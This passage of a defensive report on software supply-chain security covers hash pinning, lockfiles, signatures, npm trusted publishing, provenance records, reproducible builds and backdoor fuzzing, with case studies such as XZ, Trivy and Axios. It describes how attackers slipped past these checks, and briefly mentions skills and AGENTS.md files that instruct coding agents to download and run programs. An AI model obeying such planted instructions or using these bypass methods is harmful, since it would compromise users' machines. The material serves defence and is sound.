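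The software must also reject anything that has no recorded hash. Otherwise, it would accept a newly added tool server like SANDWORM_MODE's or a new AGENTS.md file like the one in NVIDIA's test. The approved hashes should be stored where neither the agent nor its packages can edit them, because malicious code could add its own hash to the list.

Each update needs a new approval, because the old one applied only to the text the reviewer read. As with a lockfile, the pin gives no protection against a malicious update if the software records the new hash automatically. The reviewer can start with the changes between versions, which in Paperclip's case would have shown a new document with instructions for the agent to download and run a program. A scanner should then check the whole skill again, because a harmless-looking new line may send the agent to a document that it previously had no reason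 to open.

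## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A team can pin packages by hash, as it does skills, and the installer can often check which account or build pipeline published a package. These integrity checks don't analyze what the code does, so they can run on every installation with few false alarms, but they miss a planted change that arrives by the expected route.

### Hashes and lockfiles

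An npm lockfile stores each dependency's version, download address and hash, and the installer checks every download against the hash. npm normally uses SHA-512, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-512 hash. A match therefore proves that the file hasn't changed since npm recorded the hash, but not that it was safe then.

The protection a lockfile gives depends on which command the agent runs. npm install can update the lockfile to fit an edited manifest, recording new hashes when it does. The stricter npm ci installs only what is in the lockfile and stops if the manifest doesn't match it. An agent that only needs to build and test a project should use npm ci.

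Without a lockfile, the installer can choose any version the manifest's range allows. In the March 2026 attack on Axios, a project that accepted any 1.x version from 1.13.6 upwards could have received the malicious version 1.14.1, but one that accepted only 1.13.x versions could not (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*).

An attacker who can edit the lockfile can change both the download address and the hash, so the new download will match the new hash. Lockfiles therefore need a mandatory owner as much as manifests do, even though they can contain thousands of machine-written lines.

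### Signatures

To sign a file, the publisher calculates its hash and combines it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the key. Unlike a lockfile, a signature works for a version that the user has never installed. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file, but not that this person was the key's rightful owner or that the file is harmless.

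What a signature proves also depends on who holds the key. npm signs every version it accepts, so its signature shows that the file came from npm unaltered. npm will also sign a release that a thief uploads from a stolen account. If the maintainer also signs releases with a key she keeps on a separate device, a thief who has only her npm login can't forge her signature. This protects users only if they know which key to expect and refuse releases that aren't signed with it.

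### Trusted publishing

Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes a trusted-publishing registration as a policy for who may publish a package and from where. On npm with GitHub, it works like this:

1. The maintainer registers a repository and the filename of a workflow with npm.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository, workflow and branch.
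3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and filename with the registered ones.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

Anyone who can run their own code in the named workflow can therefore publish. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points out that npm also doesn't require a particular branch by default, although the token identifies it. The attackers who compromised Red Hat's packages in June 2026 exploited this by putting their workflow, under the right filename, on short-lived branches where the rules protecting the main branch didn't apply. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, notes that the provenance records accurately identified the temporary branches, but nobody checked them.

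In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed that npm compared repositories by name without checking the permanent number that GitHub also puts in the token. If a maintainer had renamed or deleted a package's repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own.

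A release published this way would have a valid provenance record that named the attacker's repository. But that repository would have the name the maintainer once used, so a user would notice the change of owner only by comparing the permanent numbers. Few people will do this by hand for every package an agent installs. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies.

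Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. Unused new registrations now expire after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether it also tied older registrations this way. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw, so there is no detection time to report.

### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

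GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that trusted publishing automatically attaches a provenance record to each release unless the maintainer opts out. The record contains the release's hash and identifies the repository, commit and workflow that produced it. To check the record, the user's software verifies its signature and confirms that the hash of the download matches the one in the record. The software should also check that the repository is the one the user expects, because otherwise a valid record proves only that the file came from some repository.

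SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that rates how hard such a record is to forge:

| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the project's own build commands |

SLSA has separate levels for how a project controls changes to its source. Neither set certifies that the source is benign.

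In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) calls them the first documented malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the attackers planted files in a cache that the release pipeline later used, then took the pipeline's identity token from memory. SLSA level 3 is meant to rule out such interference between builds, but a valid signature doesn't prove that a build service meets that level. An outside researcher detected the attack within 20 minutes. GitHub has since restricted less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache, which also makes attacks like the one on Cline harder (GitHub, 2026).

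An attacker can also change the source itself. Cycode (2026) reports that an attacker used a maintainer's stolen GitHub identity to push malicious code directly to the main branch of keyv, a popular caching library, at 09:02 UTC on August 4. The malicious release was on npm by 09:35. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* explains that the release had valid provenance because the project's real pipeline had built it from the project's real repository.

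The same thing happened to a tool server, dforge-mcp, on September 9. An attacker who could already change its main branch rewrote the release workflow to publish without supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that the malicious release would pass npm's signature and provenance check. The release remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes. Its malicious code ran only when somebody started the server, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

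### Valid provenance and malware in August 2026

On August 28, 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package with about 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) traces this to the project's release workflow, which anyone on GitHub could start by commenting "npm publish" on a pull request. The workflow fetched the pull request's code and installed its dependencies in a job that had permission to publish, which let an install script in the attacker's pull request obtain a publishing credential.

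npm accepted the releases because the repository and workflow were the registered ones. Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, confirms that the provenance was real, but warns that it shows only that the job ran in that repository. Anyone who upgraded would also have had a matching hash, since npm calculated it from the malicious file.

Since June, GitHub's standard action for fetching code has refused to fetch an outsider's changes in the kinds of workflow that attackers most often abuse. This safeguard did not apply because the project's workflow fetched the pull request with ordinary git commands.

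Two rules could have stopped the releases. The first is for installers to require a matching version tag in the repository. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, found no reviewed source release that matched the malicious versions, so an installer with this rule would have refused them. It might also have refused the project's genuine test releases, which developers started with the same comment. The second is staged publishing, an option npm added in May that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, which the attacker's credential could not have completed. Since September, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve a release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware.

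The first malicious version appeared at 20:00:43 UTC, and the researcher Charlie Eriksen reported the attack publicly 18 minutes later. The attacker published five more versions after his report. The entry in OSV, a public malware database, is dated 22:59 (*MAL-2026-15494*, 2026), and npm had removed all ten versions by about 23:11. A tool that relied on this database would have given no warning for nearly the whole attack.

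### The compromises of March 2026

Attackers compromised four widely used projects in 12 days: the security scanners Trivy and KICS, which many companies run in their build pipelines, and the libraries LiteLLM and Axios.

| Target | What the attacker did | What would have stopped it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's GitHub action | Moved 76 of 77 version tags to malicious code | Naming the action by its commit hash | Contained after about 3 hours, but some users exposed for 12 |
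| Trivy program | Published version 0.69.4 through the project's own pipeline | Staying on an earlier version, pinned by hash | Available for 3 hours 20 minutes |
| KICS's GitHub actions | Moved version tags to malicious code | Naming the actions by their commit hashes | Exposed for 3 hours 52 minutes |
| LiteLLM | Published two versions with stolen credentials | A lockfile with an earlier version | Available for under 3 hours |
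| Axios | Published two versions from the maintainer's account | A lockfile, or in one case a rule requiring trusted publishing | A maintainer responded after 76 minutes, and npm removed both after about 3 hours |

For KICS and LiteLLM, the times show how long users were at risk, so somebody probably noticed the attacks sooner.

The first three attacks were linked. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that attackers stole a powerful token from Aqua's security tool Trivy in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and the attackers returned on March 19. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) describes how they used stolen credentials to get into KICS. They then published malicious versions of LiteLLM, using publishing credentials that had been exposed when LiteLLM's pipeline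 ran Trivy.

As in the tj-actions attack, workflows that named Trivy's action by tag ran the malicious code. Naming it by commit hash would have kept them on the old code, although a hash doesn't control what an action downloads when it runs. The attackers copied each original commit's author, date and message but not GitHub's signature, so the replacements were unsigned. A rule requiring signed commits could have caught the change, but workflows don't check commit signatures when they fetch an action.

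GitHub also showed an "Immutable" label beside the altered tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them. Only the tag for version 0.35.0 stayed clean. Aqua gives two explanations, that GitHub's protection for immutable releases worked and that the attackers had a reason to leave that tag alone, so it's unclear whether the protection stopped anything.

The malicious Trivy program was different because the project's own release process built it. A hash or signature produced by that process would have matched the malicious file. The attackers published two more versions on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged programs, on March 22 at about 16:00 UTC. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), Docker worked with Aqua to remove the malicious versions about 16 hours later.

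The Axios attacker left the clearest evidence in npm's public information. Tafani-Dereeper compared versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1 and found that the malicious 1.14.1 lacked the trusted-publishing record that 1.14.0 had, and that the maintainer's email address had changed. But VentureBeat (2026) reports that npm had no rule to reject a release without provenance, and that an old publishing token still worked alongside trusted publishing.

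Even that rule might have missed the second malicious version, 0.30.4. Axios used trusted publishing only for its 1.x releases and still published 0.x releases with a long-lived token. If an installer had compared each release with the previous one in the same series, the missing provenance record would have looked normal. A project gets the full benefit of trusted publishing only if it uses it for every series and disables the other ways to publish.

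npm had overhauled its logins in December 2025, but The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) warned that developers could still create 90-day tokens that bypassed the second login step. In June 2026, npm began blocking high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address. This would probably have delayed the Axios attacker, who had changed the address before publishing. An attacker who leaves the address alone avoids the delay.

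### File monitoring

File monitoring applies the same comparison to a computer's own files. The program records the hashes of important files when they are in a known good state. It recalculates the hashes later, or whenever a file changes, and raises an alert if they differ. A match proves that the files haven't changed since the program recorded their hashes, but not that they were clean at the start or that nothing harmful is running in memory.

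The source files on a build machine should match the commit throughout the build. ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers' code downloaded malicious source files and inserted them into Trivy's build. Comparing the source files with the intended commit just before compilation could have exposed this, provided the attackers' code could not interfere with the comparison.

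CrowdStrike found with SANDWORM_MODE that normal agent activity on developers' computers can look much like an attack. A team can limit alerts to files that rarely change, such as login keys, programs that run at startup and the settings that control an agent's hooks. One of the malicious LiteLLM versions installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, which such an alert could have caught.

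The timing of a check also matters. The malicious package in the Axios attack deleted its install script after running and replaced its manifest with a clean copy. Anyone who inspected the manifest the next day would have found nothing wrong, but a monitor that records each change would have logged the replacement. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool that can search developers' computers for the filenames used in the August attack, which is useful mainly for finding victims of that attack.

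### GitLab's pipeline policies

After the March attacks, GitLab published free policies that add mandatory checks to every pipeline in a company. Developers can't remove these checks or skip them with a marker in the commit message. Miasma's commits used such a marker to skip ordinary pipelines on GitHub.

The dependency policy has three checks for JavaScript projects. The first installs from the lockfile with install scripts disabled, and fails if the manifest and lockfile disagree or a hash doesn't match. The second compares the lockfile with a list of known malicious versions. The third looks for installed packages that aren't in the lockfile. For Python projects, the third check instead searches for startup files containing suspicious code, like the one in LiteLLM.

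The search for unlisted packages probably would not have flagged plain-crypto-js, the malicious dependency that the attacker added to Axios, although GitLab says it would have. When a developer upgraded Axios, npm would have listed the package in the lockfile. The list of malicious versions would have caught it, but only after somebody identified the attack and updated the list. The lockfile check would also miss an edit if the attacker changed both the download address and the hash so that they matched. GitLab separately lets a company require its security team to approve any lockfile change, so that a person would at least see the edit.

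The Python search needs no advance knowledge of the attack, but it covers only one of the two malicious LiteLLM versions. The other hid its code in an ordinary program file, so the policy would depend on the list to catch it. The check also has to inspect the installed files without starting Python in the same environment, because starting it could run the malicious code.

The policy for tools checks the pipeline's configuration and compares the name and tag of each container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) with an approved list. If the list had allowed only older Trivy tags, the policy would have blocked version 0.69.4 from the start. It would not have detected malicious code behind an approved tag, because the published policy checks tags instead of hashes. GitLab acknowledges this and says companies can extend the policy to require hashes.

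GitLab supplies sample violations for testing the policies but reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Four attacks and five checks

The table below assumes that the registry signs the releases and that the user recorded the hash before the attack.

| Attack | Pinned hash | Signature | Trusted publishing | Provenance record | File monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered download | Catches it | Catches it | Doesn't apply | Catches it | Unlikely to catch it |
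| Stolen publishing account | Keeps the old version until an upgrade | Passes | Blocks it if the project allows no other way to publish | Missing, which catches it if the installer requires a record | May catch changes the code makes to files |
| Hijacked build pipeline | Keeps the old version until an upgrade | Passes | Passes | Passes, but may show an unusual branch or commit | May catch source files that change during the build |
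| Malicious change merged after review | Keeps the old version until an upgrade | Passes | Passes | Passes | May catch changes the code makes to files |

A pinned hash helps against all four attacks, but it only delays a project's exposure to a malicious release. That delay would have been enough in March and August, because defenders removed each malicious version within a day. It would not be enough against a planted change that goes unnoticed for months, since the project will eventually upgrade.

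Checking the branch and commit in a provenance record can expose some hijacked pipelines. But if the attacker changes only the files on the build machine, the record may look normal. Rebuilding the release from its source on a separate machine could reveal the added code, but not a malicious change that reviewers had merged.

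## Comparing a release with its source code

Reviewers read a project's source code, but users and agents install a release built from it. Code review can't catch a change planted after the source is finished, so somebody has to compare the release with the source.

### Three releases that did not match their source

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Intruders put malware on the machine that built Orion. When a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards, so developers who looked at the source saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them in 2020. The security company FireEye found the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in to its own network. A second build on a clean machine would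 have produced a program without the backdoor, but outsiders could not have made one to compare with the release because Orion's source code was private.

The XZ Utils attacker was one of the project's maintainers. Most Linux systems include this compression software, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Another account pressed Collin about his slow releases, and by December 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes alone. In February 2024, Jia Tan added test files to the repository with a backdoor hidden in them, and released version 5.6.0 the next day.

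The test files did nothing by themselves. The release archive also contained an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a file of build instructions, which extracted the backdoor and added it to the compression library. That file was not in the repository, so it was also missing from the archives that GitHub automatically makes from the repository for each release. But Jia Tan also uploaded archives by hand, and many Linux distributions built from those.

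*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains that Jia Tan had built and signed the malicious xz archives. Checking the signatures did not reveal the problem because they correctly showed that a maintainer had released the archives. GitHub's automatic archives carry no developer's signature, so a distribution that required one would have chosen the malicious archive over the safer one.

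Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while investigating why logins through ssh, the standard program for remote access, were using too much processor time. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to the project's own releases. He published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after version 5.6.0 appeared. Few distributions had included the malicious versions by then, and most of those only in pre-release systems.

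Another mismatch was discovered in January 2026 in packages for dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Hacker News reports that an attacker published four malicious versions of dYdX's npm package and one of its PyPI package. All five stole cryptocurrency wallet credentials, and the PyPI version also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. dYdX said the versions on its GitHub page did not contain the malware. The attacker used legitimate publishing credentials, probably from a compromised developer account, although nobody had confirmed this.

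### Comparing the files

The simplest comparison lists the files that are in the release but not in the repository, sometimes called phantom files. Guo and colleagues mention LastJSMile, a tool for npm that searches these files for suspicious patterns. A list of phantom files for XZ would have included build-to-host.m4. This method would probably have missed the dYdX attack, because the malicious code was in files that the packages normally contain. Comparing the contents of those files with the repository should have revealed it.

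Either comparison also finds many harmless differences. Malka describes a proposal for NixOS, a Linux distribution, to check that release archives were identical to GitHub's, and concludes that it doesn't work in practice. Maintainers often add manuals and ready-made build scripts to an archive so that users need fewer tools to build the program. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers the freedom to add such files a feature. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on and found that only 10 used the automatically generated archive. About 42 used archives that the projects had made or distributed separately, and the source of the code in the other 9 couldn't be identified.

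A reviewer who had looked at the XZ differences one by one could still have caught the attack. The malicious line was in build-to-host.m4, a standard file that many projects copy, and Freund found that the original file did not contain it. A project can also remove most of the harmless differences by making the archive reproducible, as PostgreSQL does. Anyone can then regenerate the archive from the repository and check that nobody has added anything.

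For packages written entirely in Python, the installed files are mostly the source files, so a direct comparison is easier. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, compared the Python files in published packages with the repositories that two rebuilding tools had identified, ignoring comments and formatting. All the Python files matched for 83.9% of the releases rebuilt by Macaron, Oracle's tool, and 93.8% of those rebuilt by Google's OSS Rebuild. The comparison did not cover other kinds of file, and mismatches often had innocent causes, such as files that the build had generated.

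The comparison also has to use the right commit. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library, Macaron used the commit named in the provenance record. That commit had started the release process, but a later one changed the version number, so Macaron built version 1.5.1. Version tags can also point to the wrong commit, as they did in the attack on Trivy.

### Rebuilding the release

When a release contains compiled or generated files, a checker has to rebuild them from source and compare the results. If the build is reproducible, people can establish trust in the release by comparing the results of several independent builders, as *Reproducible Builds* (2021) explains. Each builder has to find the commit, install the same versions of the build tools, run the build and compare the hash of the output with that of the published file.

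In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an outsider can do this automatically, using the latest releases of 34,005 packages from four registries, including RubyGems (for Ruby). This table covers the releases without provenance records. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | All sampled releases that matched |
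|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The true rates are probably lower, because Solarin and colleagues left out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry. But a better tool might rebuild some releases that theirs could not. The most common obstacle was finding the source commit. Releases with provenance records matched more often, but mainly because the projects that publish such records have more orderly builds. Using the recorded commit instead of guessing it raised the share of matches by at most 3.6 percentage points.

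Solarin and colleagues counted a release as matching even if its timestamps or certain descriptive files differed. Dietrich and White show how much stricter a bit-for-bit test is. They used two tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild, to try to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, excluding any with compiled parts. Macaron completed 68.0% of the rebuilds and OSS Rebuild completed 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's completed rebuilds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published file.

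Old releases can also become impossible to check because they no longer build. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) studies F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. It reports that only 15,831 of 18,904 once-reproducible app versions (83.7%) could still be built. Rebuilding a release when it appears and keeping the result therefore makes sense.

These rates are too low for a company to restrict its agents to packages that somebody has rebuilt. On npm, such a rule would block about 73% of the releases in the first table. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries start by publishing the results and showing warnings, then set stricter requirements for important packages. A company could also hold back an update when a package that has always matched stops matching.

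*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility doesn't protect users unless independent verifiers check releases by rebuilding them and package managers act on the results, and that very few verifiers exist. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) describes setting one up. The verifier uncovered a security-relevant packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, which installs the certificates that websites use for encryption. The fault was not an attack, but nobody had noticed it before.

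### Harmless differences and false alarms

Solarin and colleagues investigated 134 releases that did not match exactly and found 185 causes. A coding agent did most of this work. It had to test each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding the package to see whether the match improved. In 47 cases the build tools or dependencies were different versions. For example, the publisher of one Python package had used version 3.2.3 of a tool that generates C code, but the rebuild installed 3.2.6, which generated slightly different code. In another 38 cases the project's pipeline had edited the source before building, and in 28 it had generated extra files.

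Solarin and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by running each project's own release workflow again, but this improved the result for only five of 210 releases. Rerunning the workflow would also be a weaker security check, because an attacker who had changed the workflow could make the rebuild add the same planted code.

A company that investigated every Python release that wasn't bit-for-bit identical to its rebuild would have to investigate more than 80% of the completed comparisons. Dietrich and White built a tool, daleq4py, to ignore differences that don't affect what a package does, such as the name of the build tool. Among releases whose Python files matched the repository, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's. A person would still have to examine the remaining 1,167 from OSS Rebuild, which would take nearly 195 hours at ten minutes each.

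A tool could miss a planted change in any difference it ignores. In an npm manifest, for example, it can safely ignore a changed description but not a new install script. Dietrich and White designed their rules to ignore only information that can't affect behaviour, but people checked the rules by reading them, without a formal proof. Solarin and colleagues warn that a match under their loosest standard doesn't prove that the ignored differences are harmless. Neither study tested its tool on planted changes, so neither gives a detection rate.

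### Would a rebuild have exposed XZ?

Freund's report shows that most of the XZ backdoor was in the repository, hidden in the test files. Only the instructions that activated it were missing, so an archive made from the repository would not have matched the malicious one. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) cites this mismatch to argue that reproducible builds can prevent similar attacks, but it incorrectly says that the backdoor was not in the repository.

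Lins and colleagues object that a rebuild from the malicious archive will contain the backdoor and match the distributed program exactly. The rebuilder has to start from the repository.

Malka tested this on NixOS, which had shipped the malicious version. He built XZ from the maintainer's malicious archive and again from GitHub's, and the two copies of the compression library were identical. The backdoor installed itself only during builds of Debian or Red Hat-style packages, so NixOS's copy did not contain it. When Malka made the build look like one of those, the libraries differed. The one from the malicious archive was 258 kilobytes, against 210 for the other, and contained a function that analysts had already linked to the backdoor.

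The method would therefore have worked on a system that the attack targeted, if someone had been using it there. On NixOS it would have found nothing, even though NixOS was using a malicious archive. Comparing the archives themselves works whether or not the backdoor activates, but it produces many more harmless differences. A distribution could use both methods and have a person examine any extra file that runs during the build.

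NixOS used the maintainer's archive because it needs XZ early to unpack other programs, including the tool that would prepare XZ's own source for building. The maintainer's archive was already prepared. Malka proposes building XZ again from GitHub's archive once the other tools are available, and alerting the distribution's maintainers if the results differ. This requires XZ to be reproducible, which it was in all 17 older versions of NixOS that he checked.

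### When two rebuilders disagree with the registry

Suppose the company that tests its defences on a private copy of the date library releases version 4.1.3. Its testers have altered the build machine so that it adds a harmless install script to the manifest. Two other teams rebuild the release from the tagged commit on their own machines:

| File | Start of its hash |
|---|---|
| Published release | 7c1e |
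| First team's rebuild | b940 |
| Second team's rebuild | b940 |

The two rebuilds agree, so random variation or a fault on one team's machine is unlikely to explain why they differ from the published file. But both teams may have made the same mistake, such as using a tag that pointed to the wrong commit or installing a newer build tool than the publisher did. So far, they can conclude only that this commit doesn't produce the published file with their tools and instructions.

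*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a monitor that rebuilds every changed package and raises an alarm if a hash doesn't match. The paper blames any mismatch on the archive that published the package. That is fair where every package is supposed to be reproducible, but not on npm or PyPI, where most mismatches are harmless.

How suspicious the teams should be depends on the project's history. Let p be the share of releases that somebody has tampered with, and h the share of untampered releases that fail to match. If tampering always causes a mismatch, then the chance that a mismatched release is malicious is

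p / (p + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious. If 80% of harmless releases also fail to match their source code, only about one mismatch in 8,000 is due to tampering. If the project is normally reproducible and only 2% of its harmless releases fail to match, about one mismatch in 200 is. A mismatch is then 40 times stronger as evidence of tampering, but most mismatches are still false alarms.

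The teams therefore need to open the files. They find that only the manifest differs, because the published version has an install script that isn't in the commit. A different tool version would not normally cause this. They now know that the script was added after the commit, and they should block the release. They still can't tell whether it came from the build machine, somebody with stolen publishing rights, or a legitimate release step that they hadn't repeated. For an outside project, asking the maintainer may not settle it, since in the XZ attack the maintainer was the attacker.

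A matching hash would have been stronger evidence, because a match can't happen by chance. It would have shown that the release was built from the commit, unless the publisher and both teams had used the same corrupted build tool.

### A corrupted compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described such a tool in a 1984 lecture. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson imagined one that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source code, it adds the same malicious behaviour to the new version of itself. Even if someone then removed every trace of the attack from the source, the compiler would keep passing it on. Rebuilders who all used this compiler would get matching hashes for a login program that contains the backdoor.

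David A. Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A. The source code of A is s, and A(s) is the program that A produces when it compiles s.

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s). Its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way, but it should do what s specifies.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C = B(s).
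3. Compile s with A and compare A(s) with C.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are the same compiler in different forms, so A(s) and C should be identical. If A inserts malicious code into new compilers, A(s) will contain that code and C won't. The comparison works only if compilation is reproducible and T does not contain a matching attack. T doesn't have to be fast or produce good programs, so an old or very simple compiler may be enough. As with other rebuilds, a mismatch may have a harmless cause.

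Another approach is to reduce the amount of software that people have to trust at the start. Malka describes how NixOS and a related system, Guix, start with a very small program and build increasingly capable tools until they have a modern compiler. Guix's developers have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes, small enough for a person to inspect by hand.

### Malicious source code matches too

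Suppose the same install script reaches the date library through a pull request that the file's owner approves, and the build machine is clean. The published release and both rebuilds have the same hash because all three contain the script. Neither a second compiler nor a list of extra files would detect it, since the script is in the source code used for the comparison.

The attack on the caching library keyv in August 2026 was of this kind, so a rebuild from the malicious commit should have contained the same code. Jia Tan could also have committed the altered build file to XZ's repository. The archive would then have matched the repository, and both of Malka's builds would have included the backdoor on a system it targeted.

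But anyone reading the repository could then have seen the build file, which is presumably why Jia Tan kept it out. Comparing releases with their source forces an attacker to put the whole planted change where reviewers can see it, though they may still be unable to read it, as with XZ's test files. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that generate such files instead of the finished files, so that reviewers can read the commands.

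## What running the code reveals

When a maintainer merges a planted change without understanding it, the release matches its source and every signature is valid. Running the code may still expose the change. However well an attacker disguises code that steals passwords, it eventually has to open the password file and contact a server. It does both through *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system that a monitor can record without analyzing the source code.

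The code can do harm wherever it runs, though, as it did on the security company's scanner in Anthropic's July incident. A test also reveals only what the code does during the test. Most known malware acts early. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the malicious packages found in a three-month search of PyPI acted during installation, and another 4.2% when a program loaded the package. Sandbox scanners can observe both stages. A backdoor is harder to catch because it may do nothing until somebody sends it a secret input.

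### Comparing a program before and after a change

Lily, the tool described in *Not In My Git Yard*, looks for backdoors by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer makes random changes to existing inputs and keeps the results that reach new parts of the code. Developers normally use fuzzing to find crashes, but a backdoor needn't crash anything. Lily therefore records which types of system call each input causes, and compares two versions of the program:

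1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from tests of earlier versions. It treats each combination of system calls that it sees as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, looking for inputs that cause any other combination.
3. It runs each such input on the old version. If the old version doesn't produce the same combination, Lily raises an alarm and lists the changed lines responsible.

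In 2011, attackers put a backdoor into a release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server. Anyone who logged in with a username containing a smiley face could take control of the machine. When the fuzzer generates such a username, the altered server opens a new network port and starts a command shell. None of the saved inputs makes it do this, and the previous release doesn't do it either. Lily's report on this backdoor contains seven lines of code, while the two releases differ by 1,407 lines.

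Both comparisons are needed to keep false alarms down. When Lily flagged any behaviour new since the old version, it wrongly flagged harmless commits in 10% of runs and harmless releases in 58%. When it flagged any behaviour unusual for the new version, the rates were 14% for commits and 20% for releases. Requiring both conditions cut the rates to 0.2% and 4.3%.

### What Lily caught

The researchers tested Lily on 13 backdoors, three from real attacks and ten made for testing. They planted each in a commit and in three or four releases of the same program, which gave 13 commits and 50 releases. They ran Lily 20 times on each of these 63 changes because fuzzing is random and its results can vary between runs.

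| Program | Commit runs that caught the backdoor | Release runs that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| libpng (images) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 31 of 80 (39%) |
| libsndfile (sound) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| ProFTPD (file transfer) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 34 of 80 (43%) |
| PHP, 2021 attack (web) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 71 of 80 (89%) |
| SQLite3 (database) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 79 of 80 (99%) |
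| Lua (programming language) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| libxml2 (documents) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Five others | 100 of 100 (100%) | 380 of 380 (100%) |
| **Total** | **233 of 260 (90%)** | **828 of 1,000 (83%)** |

libpng, libsndfile and ProFTPD account for most of the misses in releases. A fuzzer needs a *harness*, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. libpng's harness, for example, loads each input as an image. If the harness never uses some part of the program, a backdoor there won't run, however many inputs the fuzzer tries. Some of the older releases of these three programs had only early harnesses, whereas the commit tests mostly used more mature ones. Without these three programs, Lily's detection rate for releases would have been 96%.

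Testing caught every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, so repeating a test helps. For the libsndfile commit, three runs would have about a 96% chance of catching the backdoor at least once (1 − 0.35^3). Extending a single run to as much as an hour raised detection only slightly.

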